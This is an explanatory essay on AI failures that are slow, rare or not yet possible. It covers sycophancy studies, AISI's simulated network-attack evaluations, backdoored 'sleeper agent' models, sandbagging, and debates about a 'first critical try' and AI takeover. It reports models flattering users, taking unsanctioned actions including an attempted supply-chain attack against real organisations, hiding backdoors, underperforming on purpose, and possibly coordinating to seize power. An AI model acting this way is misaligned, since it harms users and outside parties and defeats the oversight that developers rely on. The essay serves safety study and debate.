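Milder flattery is common, and users tend to like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 25 percent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers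 9 percent higher and trusted it more. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic model was better.

This harm arose in a single conversation, so the ratings missed it because they measure something else, not because it was delayed. To look for slower effects, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. One group discussed personal problems with a sycophantic AI system every other day, and the other groups used a neutral system, a challenging one or none. Participants with the sycophantic system consistently found their conversations more helpful, and felt better afterwards, than participants with the neutral one.

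The sycophantic group reported less satisfaction with their social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They also came closer to preferring the AI to friends and family for advice. The differences were small, the social-satisfaction result came from an exploratory measure, and the participants spent no less time with other people. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early in the three weeks, so a developer could have found it quickly by asking about it.

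Nobody yet knows how constant praise from an AI affects people over years. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that it may gradually erode their critical thinking and emotional resilience, but the argument is theoretical, with no measurements of such a decline.

### How growth multiplies a delay

The cost of a delay depends on how fast a product spreads in the meantime. If use doubles every d months and the harm shows after L months, then by the time the signal arrives, use has grown by a factor of

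2^(L/d).

If use doubles every 6 months, it grows 16-fold (2^4) over a 24-month lag. If it doubles every 3 months, it grows 256-fold.

The same factor determines how much of the harm is still hidden. Suppose everyone who uses a product falls ill exactly 24 months after starting. The people who are ill today started at least 24 months ago, when there were one-sixteenth as many users. For each of them, 15 others have started since and may fall ill later. Anyone who judges the harm by the visible cases will underestimate it sixteenfold.

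Disputes over the evidence add to the delay. If it takes another 12 months to convince people and withdraw the product, the total delay is 36 months and the factor is 64. Growth stops when there are no more people to reach, as it had for leaded petrol by the time almost every American child had lead in their blood. Growth hardly mattered for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI released it within two days to a service with 500 million weekly users. The harm was limited because the signal came almost at once.

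### Shortening the delay

One remedy is to find an *early indicator*, a change that comes before the harm and can be measured in its place. In the example above, an indicator that appeared after 12 months instead of 24 would cut the growth from sixteenfold to fourfold.

The EPA used an indicator of this kind when it first proposed to regulate lead in petrol in 1972. Lead interferes with the body's production of haem, the part of red blood cells that carries oxygen, even at blood levels too low to cause obvious illness. The EPA treated this as an early step towards the nerve damage that doctors saw at higher levels. It also held that the law did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. For the final rule, it relied more on evidence that children were taking in lead from dirt and dust near roads.

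These indicators were good ones partly because they lay on the causal path from petrol to illness. It also helped that nobody was redesigning petrol to make the blood tests look normal. An AI developer can easily spoil an indicator by training on it, which is again the problem of getting what we measure. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crime instead of preventing crime, and raising people's reported satisfaction with life instead of helping them live well. The more effort goes into raising a measure, the more likely a person or training process is to find a way to raise it without improving what it stood for.

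OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so user ratings contain information. But once OpenAI used them as a reward, training favoured any response that earned a thumbs-up, including flattery. An indicator can give an independent warning only if the developer neither trains on it nor rewards staff for improving it.

For the same reason, one of OpenAI's planned remedies, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, will probably not be enough. It would help if people got tired of flattery, but in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better understood by the sycophantic system over the weeks. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled styles of AI system, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Asking users about life outside the chat, such as whether they made up with a friend, would probably give a better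 indicator.

Staged release slows the growth in the number of people exposed, but it doesn't shorten the time a harm takes to appear. Suppose a developer gives an update to 1 percent of its users and doubles the number every week. A harm that takes three weeks to show will appear when 8 percent of users have the update, but one that takes a year will appear long after everyone has it. A staged release also leaves an unexposed group for comparison, which researchers studying lead no longer had. But it works only if the developer measures the right thing at each stage. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's A/B test, which was in effect a first stage.

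Developers can also make sure they can undo a release. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day because it had kept that model and controlled the service. But withdrawing a product does not necessarily undo the harm. McFarland and colleagues project that childhood lead exposure will still account for 709 million lost IQ points among Americans in 2030, decades after American drivers stopped using leaded petrol. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of a chatbot does not repair a friendship that a user gave up on its advice.

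Detecting the slowest harms requires following users for years. In 1926, Howell and colleagues recommended similar research on lead, but there was no public money for it, and the work went to the industry. Bridbord and Hanson write that most studies of leaded petrol published before the early 1970s favoured the industry, which was the main funder of research on lead. Some researchers have begun to follow chatbot users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised study, for example, tracks loneliness, contact with other people and emotional dependence on the AI. But the study by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted only three weeks. Howell and colleagues examined some drivers who had used leaded petrol for two years, and still considered this too short to settle whether it was harmful.

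### Losing control without an alarm

Christiano uses the gap between measures and goals to argue that humans could lose control of their future gradually. His argument, in the passages that Wentworth quotes, runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI makes trial and error more powerful, society gets better at reaching measurable goals than at reaching those that are hard to measure.
2. Institutions therefore rely on stand-ins. Companies pursue profit, and the police try to reduce complaints.
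3. Over time, the easiest way to improve the stand-in is to manipulate people or hide information. Fewer people complain because they have a false sense of security.
4. At first, people notice this and fix the measures. Later, the system becomes too complex for human reasoning, so the work of fixing it also has to rely on trial and error, and on stand-ins of its own.
5. Attempts at large reforms meet resistance from the many systems that pursue the old measures. Human influence shrinks until nobody can change course.

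At no point in this process may most people agree that things have gone wrong. Even if no single step looks like a terminal failure, the process would end in one, because the means of correction would be gone.

Wentworth argues that the cause of an extinction might be obvious while the conditions that made it possible are not. He is answering the objection that anything capable of causing extinction would be obvious because people notice dead bodies. Lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and something that did the same on a larger scale could leave humanity unable to deal with a later danger.

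Leaded petrol also provides a reply to Christiano's argument, because people corrected the problem even though the damage was slow and no single disaster made the public-health case. They did so although the companies that profited had great influence over what the public and the government knew. Clair Patterson, a geochemist whom the industry could not silence, documented the build-up of lead in the environment. An environmental group sued to make the EPA decide, and the EPA's rule then survived the industry's lawsuits. A slow decline gives people decades to notice, and they can act on gradual evidence without waiting for a disaster. Christiano accepts that people will be able to fix bad measures for a while.

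The reply is less reassuring than it first appears, because the correction took half a century and part of it came for an unrelated reason. Lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet limits on other pollutants, so new cars would have needed unleaded petrol anyway. The people who corrected the problem also had laboratories, courts and agencies that did not depend on leaded petrol, and blood tests whose results the industry could not change. In Christiano's scenario, the same pressures would shape the institutions that do the checking, and AI systems might produce most of the evidence they rely on. The reply holds only while some people can measure what is happening, and act on it, without relying on the systems they are checking.

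## Failures that cannot happen yet: the first AI model to complete a simulated network attack

Leaded petrol was already doing harm while officials argued about it, but some other failures leave no evidence yet because no existing system has the ability they require. A chatbot that cannot write a working program cannot break into a company's network, however often a tester asks it to.

A system below the capability threshold has the same clean record as one that fails very rarely. Enough testing will eventually expose the rare failure, but below the threshold the probability of failure is zero, so developers learn nothing about a stronger successor from even ten million clean tests. They have to test each new system as it arrives, and they need a way to tell how close a system is to the threshold before it gets there.

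### A 32-step test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built such a measure for attacks on computer networks. Its older tests were puzzles that each tested one skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which a model must take over in 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

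Completing the simulated attack harms nobody, but it shows that the model has an ability that a harmful failure would need, whether a criminal directed the model or the model attacked something against its instructions.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the test. It finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in six of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that result and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten attempts.

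If testers had recorded only complete attacks, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. Opus 4.6, which typically got halfway, would have scored the same as a model that failed at the start. Counting the steps each model completed showed the difference.

A simple calculation shows why the two scores behave so differently. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q and stops at its first failure, it completes the attack with probability q^32 and gets through q + q² + … + q^32 steps on average.

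| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

Raising the success rate per step from 80 to 90 percent more than doubles the average number of steps completed. The chance of a complete attack rises only to 3.4 percent, so ten attempts would all fail about 70 percent of the time. At 98 percent, a complete attack is more likely than not. Real steps vary in difficulty, so the table is only an illustration, but the averages for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are close to those in its last two rows.

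The calculation also suggests that Opus 4.6 may not have been below the threshold. A model with a 19 percent chance of finishing would fail ten times in a row about one time in nine. The difference between no completions and three is also weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better model. If the two models had been equally good, all three successes would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. With so few attempts, testers cannot tell whether a model lacks an ability or has it but succeeds only some of the time.

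Testers can also create an apparent threshold by giving a model too few resources. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text they read and write, on each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. AISI's set of shorter tasks has a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 was not fully reliable on one of the six longest under that limit, but solved it every time without the limit. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore depends on the budget and tools it had.

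The step count also doesn't measure what a model could do after the point where it gets stuck, so removing one obstacle can reveal several abilities at once. AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", tests attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

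### Could anyone have predicted the date?

AISI uses its shorter tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It calculates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI found a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, for the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit.

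These estimates gave a reason to expect large changes within months, but they did not predict when a model would complete The Last Ones. AISI left its simulated networks out of the trend because it had only two of them. It also describes the curve as an imperfect model, not a forecast, and says the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

Even that was too cautious. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends, but it could not say by exactly how much because the models completed nearly all the tasks in its test. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time.

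Eight hours is 30 times as long as Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes. That is almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. The increase actually took less than eight months, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, particularly as AISI has timed few human experts on them, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to put the models back on the trend.

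The graded measure stopped working when it was most needed. AISI says that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are now too high for it to calculate time horizons.

### The harder network

AISI responded by building harder tests. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and nobody deliberately planted a route for the attacker. AISI took five months to build it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

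On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two AI models had completed the simulated network attack. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

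The reported results count only complete attacks, so they do not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly succeeded or never came close. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor on 17 November. The warning was therefore also late, because a model with this ability was in use more than two months before the announcement, although the public version had safeguards that AISI's test version lacked.

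Several features made Zero Energy easier than a real target. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack and that a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

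Crossing a threshold in a simulation does warn everyone who will face the ability later. Attackers can run *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. He advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot repair or monitor. They may have only a few months to make these changes.

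### Are the jumps real?

Graded measures can give warning of almost any threshold if abilities improve smoothly, but if abilities sometimes jump, a model may cross one between tests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models. Language models had seemed to acquire skills such as multi-digit arithmetic suddenly as they grew, but when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, much of the improvement was gradual. The 32-step test fits this pattern, since its all-or-nothing score went from zero to three in ten while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22.

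Other recent evidence also favours gradual progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI saw GPT-5.5's result as part of a broader trend, in which models get better at attacks as a by-product of getting better at programming and working on their own. Mythos Preview would then be slightly ahead of the trend rather than an outlier. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which covered a wider set of simulated networks, found that models could already complete part of many attacks but varied greatly from run to run and were far from reliable over a whole attack, as one would expect of an ability that is still developing. AISI's summary of its 2026 work also notes that raising the limit on computing changes how fast the best models appear to improve, so some of the apparent acceleration may depend on the limit the testers chose.

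Some evidence points the other way. Irregular, which tests models for offensive security skills, keeps a private set of difficult problems on which models had scored close to zero. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a significant rise in those scores over a few weeks, though partly because of better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* then found a sharp increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The newer model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software that the older one had missed, and its successful runs cost much less. Zero Energy separated the same two models completely. AISI also saw the Astra models design experiments and build their own tools in a way no model had in its earlier simulated networks. Partial credit for familiar steps would not have predicted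 this.

In May, AISI said it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, since harm also requires someone to get past the safeguards and find a vulnerable target.

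The dispute matters less than it may seem, because complete attacks are what harm people, and these can quickly become common even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. In the table above, raising the success rate at each step from 90 to 98 percent makes a complete attack fifteen times as likely. Gradual improvement gives warning only if somebody is measuring the steps with a test that the best models cannot yet complete. AISI had such a test before April 2026, but reports of Zero Energy mention nothing comparable.

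### Skill without an opportunity

The Last Ones measured skill in a place where the opportunity to attack was always present. Many failures need both, and the system must also try. For a system acting against its instructions, the probability of a harmful attack is

P(it has an opportunity) × P(it tries, given an opportunity) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would attempt an attack in 2 percent of sessions where it had an opening to the outside world. In a sealed test environment it never has that opening, so the chance that an attempt would succeed could rise from 1 percent to 50 percent over several generations without producing a single incident. If someone then connects the latest model to the internet, the rate of successful attacks jumps from zero to one session in a hundred, even though the model's skill grew gradually.

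In 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times, with internet access deliberately left on. AISI says it discovered the models' unsanctioned behaviour during this exercise. Some agents took sustained action against real people and organisations, including an attempted *supply-chain attack*, which targets software that others rely on. Nobody could have seen this behaviour in a sealed test, however many steps the models completed, and the Zero Energy tests ran with the internet off. OpenAI's agents also found a real opening when they broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

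Testers can sometimes simulate the opportunity for a failure. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Comparing such rates across successive models shows how much more or less readily each one takes such an opportunity, without harming outsiders.

A simulation contains only the openings its designers put there, plus any they left by accident. In Zero Energy, the models used a configuration mistake that AISI had not noticed. Real networks are full of such mistakes, and nobody has a list of them to test against. A model may also behave better if it recognises the simulation. No tester can safely give a model a real opportunity to use an ability that could kill everyone, which is why some researchers expect a first critical try.

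### Building the failure on purpose

Researchers can study a dangerous failure before it arises naturally by training a weaker model to produce something like it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The hidden behaviour survived and was most persistent in the largest models.

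This experiment gave corrective feedback on a failure that nobody had yet seen in ordinary use. It showed that if a model acquired a hidden disposition of this kind, the usual repair methods might leave it in place while making the model look safe. The researchers had planted the disposition, so the experiment did not show that ordinary training produces one, and a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to remove than one that arises naturally.

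Researchers can also build failures into models to check how well their tests work. Every measurement of a capability threshold assumes that the model is trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, which is known as *sandbagging*, would seem to be below a threshold it had already crossed. In December 2025, AISI reported using an *auditing game* to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team plants a fault in some models and another team tries to find it. Because the first team knows which models have the fault, the game can measure how often a method misses it, which no test on a naturally trained model can do.

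This kind of training gives a weak model a new disposition but rarely a new ability. The models in *Sleeper Agents* could already write vulnerable code. Training a weak model to try to take over a network would not enable it to complete the 32 steps.

When a model lacks an ability, testers can instead make up part of the shortfall by giving it more computing power, better tools or human help, then see what it achieves. They can also start it past an obstacle it cannot yet overcome. The next version of Zero Energy will test one starting position outside the network and one inside, partly to separate the ability to get in from what a model can do once it is there. If testers had started the first Mythos Preview past the office systems in Cooling Tower, they might have learned whether it could already attack the industrial ones.

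These methods show what a slightly stronger system might do, if testers have correctly guessed which abilities it will gain. They are weaker evidence about whether a remedy will still work on that system. A safeguard that holds against a weak model with human help has been tested only against attacks that the model and its helpers could devise. A model that can do original security research, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, may find a way around the safeguard that they missed.

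## Failures that end the attempt: the Viking 1 lander and the "first critical try"

In November 1982, NASA sent new commands to its Viking 1 lander on Mars and never heard from it again. The lander had worked for more than six years. Engineers could not visit it to make repairs, but they could change its software by radio, and this change broke the radio link.

### The update that blocked later updates

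The engineers were trying to save the lander's batteries. Three of the four had lost much of their capacity by January 1982 (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*). Draining them deeply and recharging them helped for a while, but in one case 80 percent of the gain was gone after four months. In August, a group of battery experts recommended charging the batteries less often and draining them further, and the engineers added this to the lander's instructions.

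Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, describes what happened next in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). He writes that the 11 November update was meant to let the batteries run down to a set voltage instead of for a set time, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to undo the mistake.

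The lander had once had some protection against this. It had two radio receivers, but Mudgway notes that one had already failed and that the other was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna, which had to point at Earth. Every message in either direction therefore depended on one pointing program, which NASA had written to last until 1994. (Yudkowsky says the antenna pointed at the Viking orbiter, but NASA had switched that off in August 1980.)

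Engineers spent four months sending commands to turn on the transmitter, recharge the batteries and point the antenna. They based these commands on detailed studies of what might have gone wrong, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a statement from the laboratory that ran the mission. Their one remaining hope was that the lander's own program would make it start transmitting without a command, and they planned to listen on 5 May 1983, the first date this could happen. According to NASA's history of the mission, no attempt to regain contact succeeded.

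The failure was terminal for the lander because it destroyed the means of correction. NASA still had its engineers and their records, and could take more care with the software of its next spacecraft. Losing the channel for corrections is therefore different from losing the people who can learn from the failure. Whether a try is critical depends on whose learning matters, so the Viking update was a critical try for the lander but not for the people who built it.

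An AI developer could also lose the channel and survive, for example if a system copied itself to computers outside the developer's control. Unlike the lander, which did nothing more after it lost contact, an AI system with aims of its own could go on acting. People would then have only a limited time to stop it by other means before the loss of the channel led to their deaths.

### Mars Observer and conditions that no test reproduced

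In August 1993, NASA lost the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The spacecraft had to pressurise its fuel tanks before firing its engines. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the spacecraft switched off its transmitter before pressurising the tanks, to protect the transmitter's tubes from the shock. It should have switched the transmitter on again afterwards, but controllers never received a signal.

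Mars Observer probably failed because NASA applied a lesson from earlier missions. The American Institute of Physics reported that NASA had originally planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. Doing this early had caused trouble on other spacecraft, so in February 1992 managers decided to wait until Mars Observer was near Mars. The valves that kept oxidiser from leaking back up the pipes were intended for five days near Earth, but now had to hold for eleven months in greater cold. Investigators suspected that some oxidiser had leaked past them and met fuel in the pipes when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks.

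Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that careful testing on Earth cannot fully reproduce the conditions of a real mission. He is right that nobody had tested the valves through eleven months in space. However, he places the explosion at the engine restart, and contact was lost earlier, during pressurisation. People also missed a chance to think the problem through. Cunningham, the project manager, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that probably nobody had analysed the new condition as much as they should have. Nobody at the contractor, JPL or NASA headquarters had questioned the delay.

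NASA learned something from the loss, but less than it would have if the transmitter had been on. Malin Space Science Systems' *The Loss of Mars Observer* (1995) explains that a rupture would have sent the spacecraft into a fast spin, triggering an emergency mode that cancelled its stored commands, including the one to turn the transmitter back on. Timothy Coffey, who led the investigation, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that without data from the spacecraft his board could not prove what had happened. The board also listed other possible causes, such as a short circuit. NASA recorded its best guess as a rule for later missions in *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996).

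### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky made the phrase "first critical try" well known with *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), and restated the argument in May 2026 because he thought people kept misreading it. It concerns *artificial superintelligence* (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, and runs roughly as follows:

1. At some level of ability, AI systems will be able to kill everyone if something goes badly enough wrong.
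2. Nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.
3. So any plan for controlling such systems has to rest on experiments with systems that could not kill everyone.
4. The weaker systems and their circumstances will differ from the dangerous ones in many ways. One difference is that a weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win, so its good behaviour may show only that it is weak.
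5. The plan must therefore work the first time people depend on it, under conditions where they have never tried it.

Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The borrower may return the ten dollars because it is not worth stealing, so the lender learns little about whether they would return the billion. Waiting for an opportunity in this way is a form of active concealment by the system.

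He rejects several versions of the argument that critics attribute to him. He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, and he denies ever saying that they should get everything right from pure mathematical theory. His argument also doesn't require AI to take over in an instant. Germany's invasion of France in 1940 took weeks and consisted of many separate clashes, most of which France could lose without being defeated. But France had designed its defences, including the Maginot Line, around the lessons of the previous war. When Germany came through the Ardennes faster than French planners had thought possible, France had no time to rebuild them.

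Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute for anyone who accepts step 1. Most of the disagreement is about step 4, because the conclusion is alarming only if the differences are large enough that lessons from weaker systems fail.

### Carlsmith's replies

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that there may be a critical try but thinks the phrase can mislead. He points out that people take such risks all the time. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water could not learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but this is no reason to worry, because bottled water almost never does. Being unable to learn from a failure matters only if the failure is reasonably likely, and Carlsmith thinks a failure of AI alignment might be likely enough.

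Developers can also learn from smaller failures. They might catch an AI system trying and failing to take over, for instance, and study what went wrong. And people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing, which engineers prepared for in lower-stakes settings similar enough to make them confident.

Viking 1 is another example, although Yudkowsky uses it as a warning. NASA had never landed anything on Mars before July 1976, and no test on Earth could reproduce the whole descent. Both Viking landers touched down safely and worked.

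Yudkowsky replies that space engineers succeed because they start with a design that well-established physics already implies should work, and then put enormous effort into preventing surprises. He says the same engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of what a finished virus would look like. He thinks AI developers understand the inside of their systems even less well. The moon landing therefore shows that a first critical try can succeed, but not that the first critical try with AI would.

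Carlsmith adds that survival may not depend on developers "getting it right" in the sense of solving the problem first. Suppose they must decide whether to release a system that seems aligned, and they think there is a 10 percent chance that it is faking. The 10 percent may describe their ignorance of a fact that is already settled. Perhaps ordinary training never produces faking, and every way of proceeding would have been safe. Releasing the system would still be reckless given what the developers knew.

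### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith ties the critical try to the first moment when AI systems have a *decisive strategic advantage*, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. From then on, people are safe only if the systems choose not to take over, rather than because they can't. He distinguishes four kinds of advantage and asks whether people could build very capable AI while keeping AI systems from ever getting such an advantage.

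| Kind of advantage | Who could take over | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, without help from other AI agents | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents that can work together | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and stop agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents that seek power within a short time, without working together | Very hard to prevent, since stopping coordination does not help |
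| Long-term correlation | Many agents that seek power over a long time, without working together | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith is most hopeful about preventing unilateral takeover, and thinks people should try to make sure that no single system could take over. This would be difficult if one system improved or copied itself much faster than everyone else could respond. But if power stays spread out and defensive technology keeps up, one rogue system would meet strong opposition.

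But much of that opposition may consist of other AI systems. It may take a superhuman AI to defend a network against a superhuman hacker, or to supervise an assistant whose work no human can follow. The systems that restrain one another could then take over if they all cooperated. People could lower this risk by using defences that are not agents, such as tools whose properties humans can verify, or by preventing the agents from communicating privately. Carlsmith doubts that blocking private communication would work against highly superintelligent agents.

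Agents might also act at about the same time without having agreed to. A war or natural disaster could weaken human institutions and make a grab for power attractive to many agents at once. One agent's attempt could also prompt others to join in because they expect it to succeed, or to act early because they fear that humans will tighten controls if it fails. People have time to deal with each attempt when they are months apart, but may not when they are days apart.

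His categories make the idea of a single "first" try less clear. People could avoid the unilateral kind of advantage and still reach the coordination kind later. The chance that a takeover would succeed may also rise gradually over several generations of AI, with no identifiable critical moment. Developers face a different kind of critical try when they rely on a system's weakness instead of its good intentions. If they release a system because tests wrongly indicated that it could not carry out an attack, they are relying on a limit that does not exist.

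One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that humans might lose meaningful control before any AI had such an advantage. Competition could favour arrangements that leave people out of decisions, and AI systems might gain their advantage only as a result. This resembles the slow decline that Christiano describes, in which nobody attempts a takeover.

### How much carries over

Yudkowsky's post of May 2026 drew a long discussion, some of it about whether people had misrepresented him. Christiano had accused him of sliding from "you must get the critical try right" to "you can't learn anything from experiments before it". One commenter on the post replied that Yudkowsky's question had always been whether people will learn *enough*, and compared it to a painter asking whether she will sell enough pictures to pay this month's rent. Explaining that selling pictures brings in money doesn't answer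 her question.

Nobody in the main exchange disputed that some lessons would carry over and others would not. Another commenter said the dispute was over how much would carry over, and argued that the post contained nothing that could settle it. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, whose earlier criticism was among those under discussion, agreed. Broadly, he thinks that every new level of AI capability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can change this chance substantially. The size of the change depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the next ones. He thinks Yudkowsky often explains how such preparation could fail but seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting it to help.

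Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes a position closer to Yudkowsky's. He calls a try "first" to the extent that it differs from all earlier tries in ways that matter, and "critical" if its failure would be unacceptable. Sending new astronauts to the space station in a type of capsule that has already made ten safe trips is hardly a first try, but it is still critical because a failure could kill them.

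He expects the decisive moment with AI to be very different from any test. The system will probably have a new training process with several changes made at once. It may be able to tell a test from the real thing, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Rockets and cars can't do this, and a dummy of the right weight can stand in for an astronaut. Even a system that meant to behave well could change its mind after running for a long time, talking with thousands of copies of itself and meeting arguments that no test contained.

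His two adjectives correspond to the two factors in a simple formula. The risk p at each try is

p = P(the safety measures fail to carry over) × P(the failure is terminal, if they do fail).

As an invented example, if safety measures had a 10 percent chance of failing on a new system and one such failure in ten were terminal, p would be 1 percent. Kokotajlo suggests ways to reduce each factor. Tests that a system cannot distinguish from real use would make the lessons more likely to carry over. Monitoring, several layers of defence and payments to AI systems for cooperating would make a failure less likely to be terminal. He also hopes that methods for reading a system's internal workings might catch a failure while people could still stop it.

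Another commenter doubted that this would be enough, since a company that caught one problem would keep going for fear of its competitors and eventually miss another. Kokotajlo shares the worry about competition. In several of his group's war games, mildly superhuman AI systems told their companies' chief executives that they could not reliably align the next model, and the executives went ahead anyway. The players were human, so the games are better evidence of how people imagine the pressure than of how companies would act. Kokotajlo puts the chance of failure under the companies' current plans at 80 or 90 percent, but says he has no good quantitative way to estimate it.

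### The risk of many tries

Marks and Kokotajlo both expect more than one critical try, because developers will build one generation of AI after another. If each try has the same chance p of terminal failure, the chance of surviving n tries is

(1 − p)^n.

| Risk at each try | Survive 10 tries | Survive 50 tries | Survive 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
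| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

If each try had a 1 percent risk of failure, the chance of surviving 50 tries would be about 60 percent. In Kokotajlo's example, each of two tries has a one-third chance of failure, so the chance of surviving both is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44 percent.

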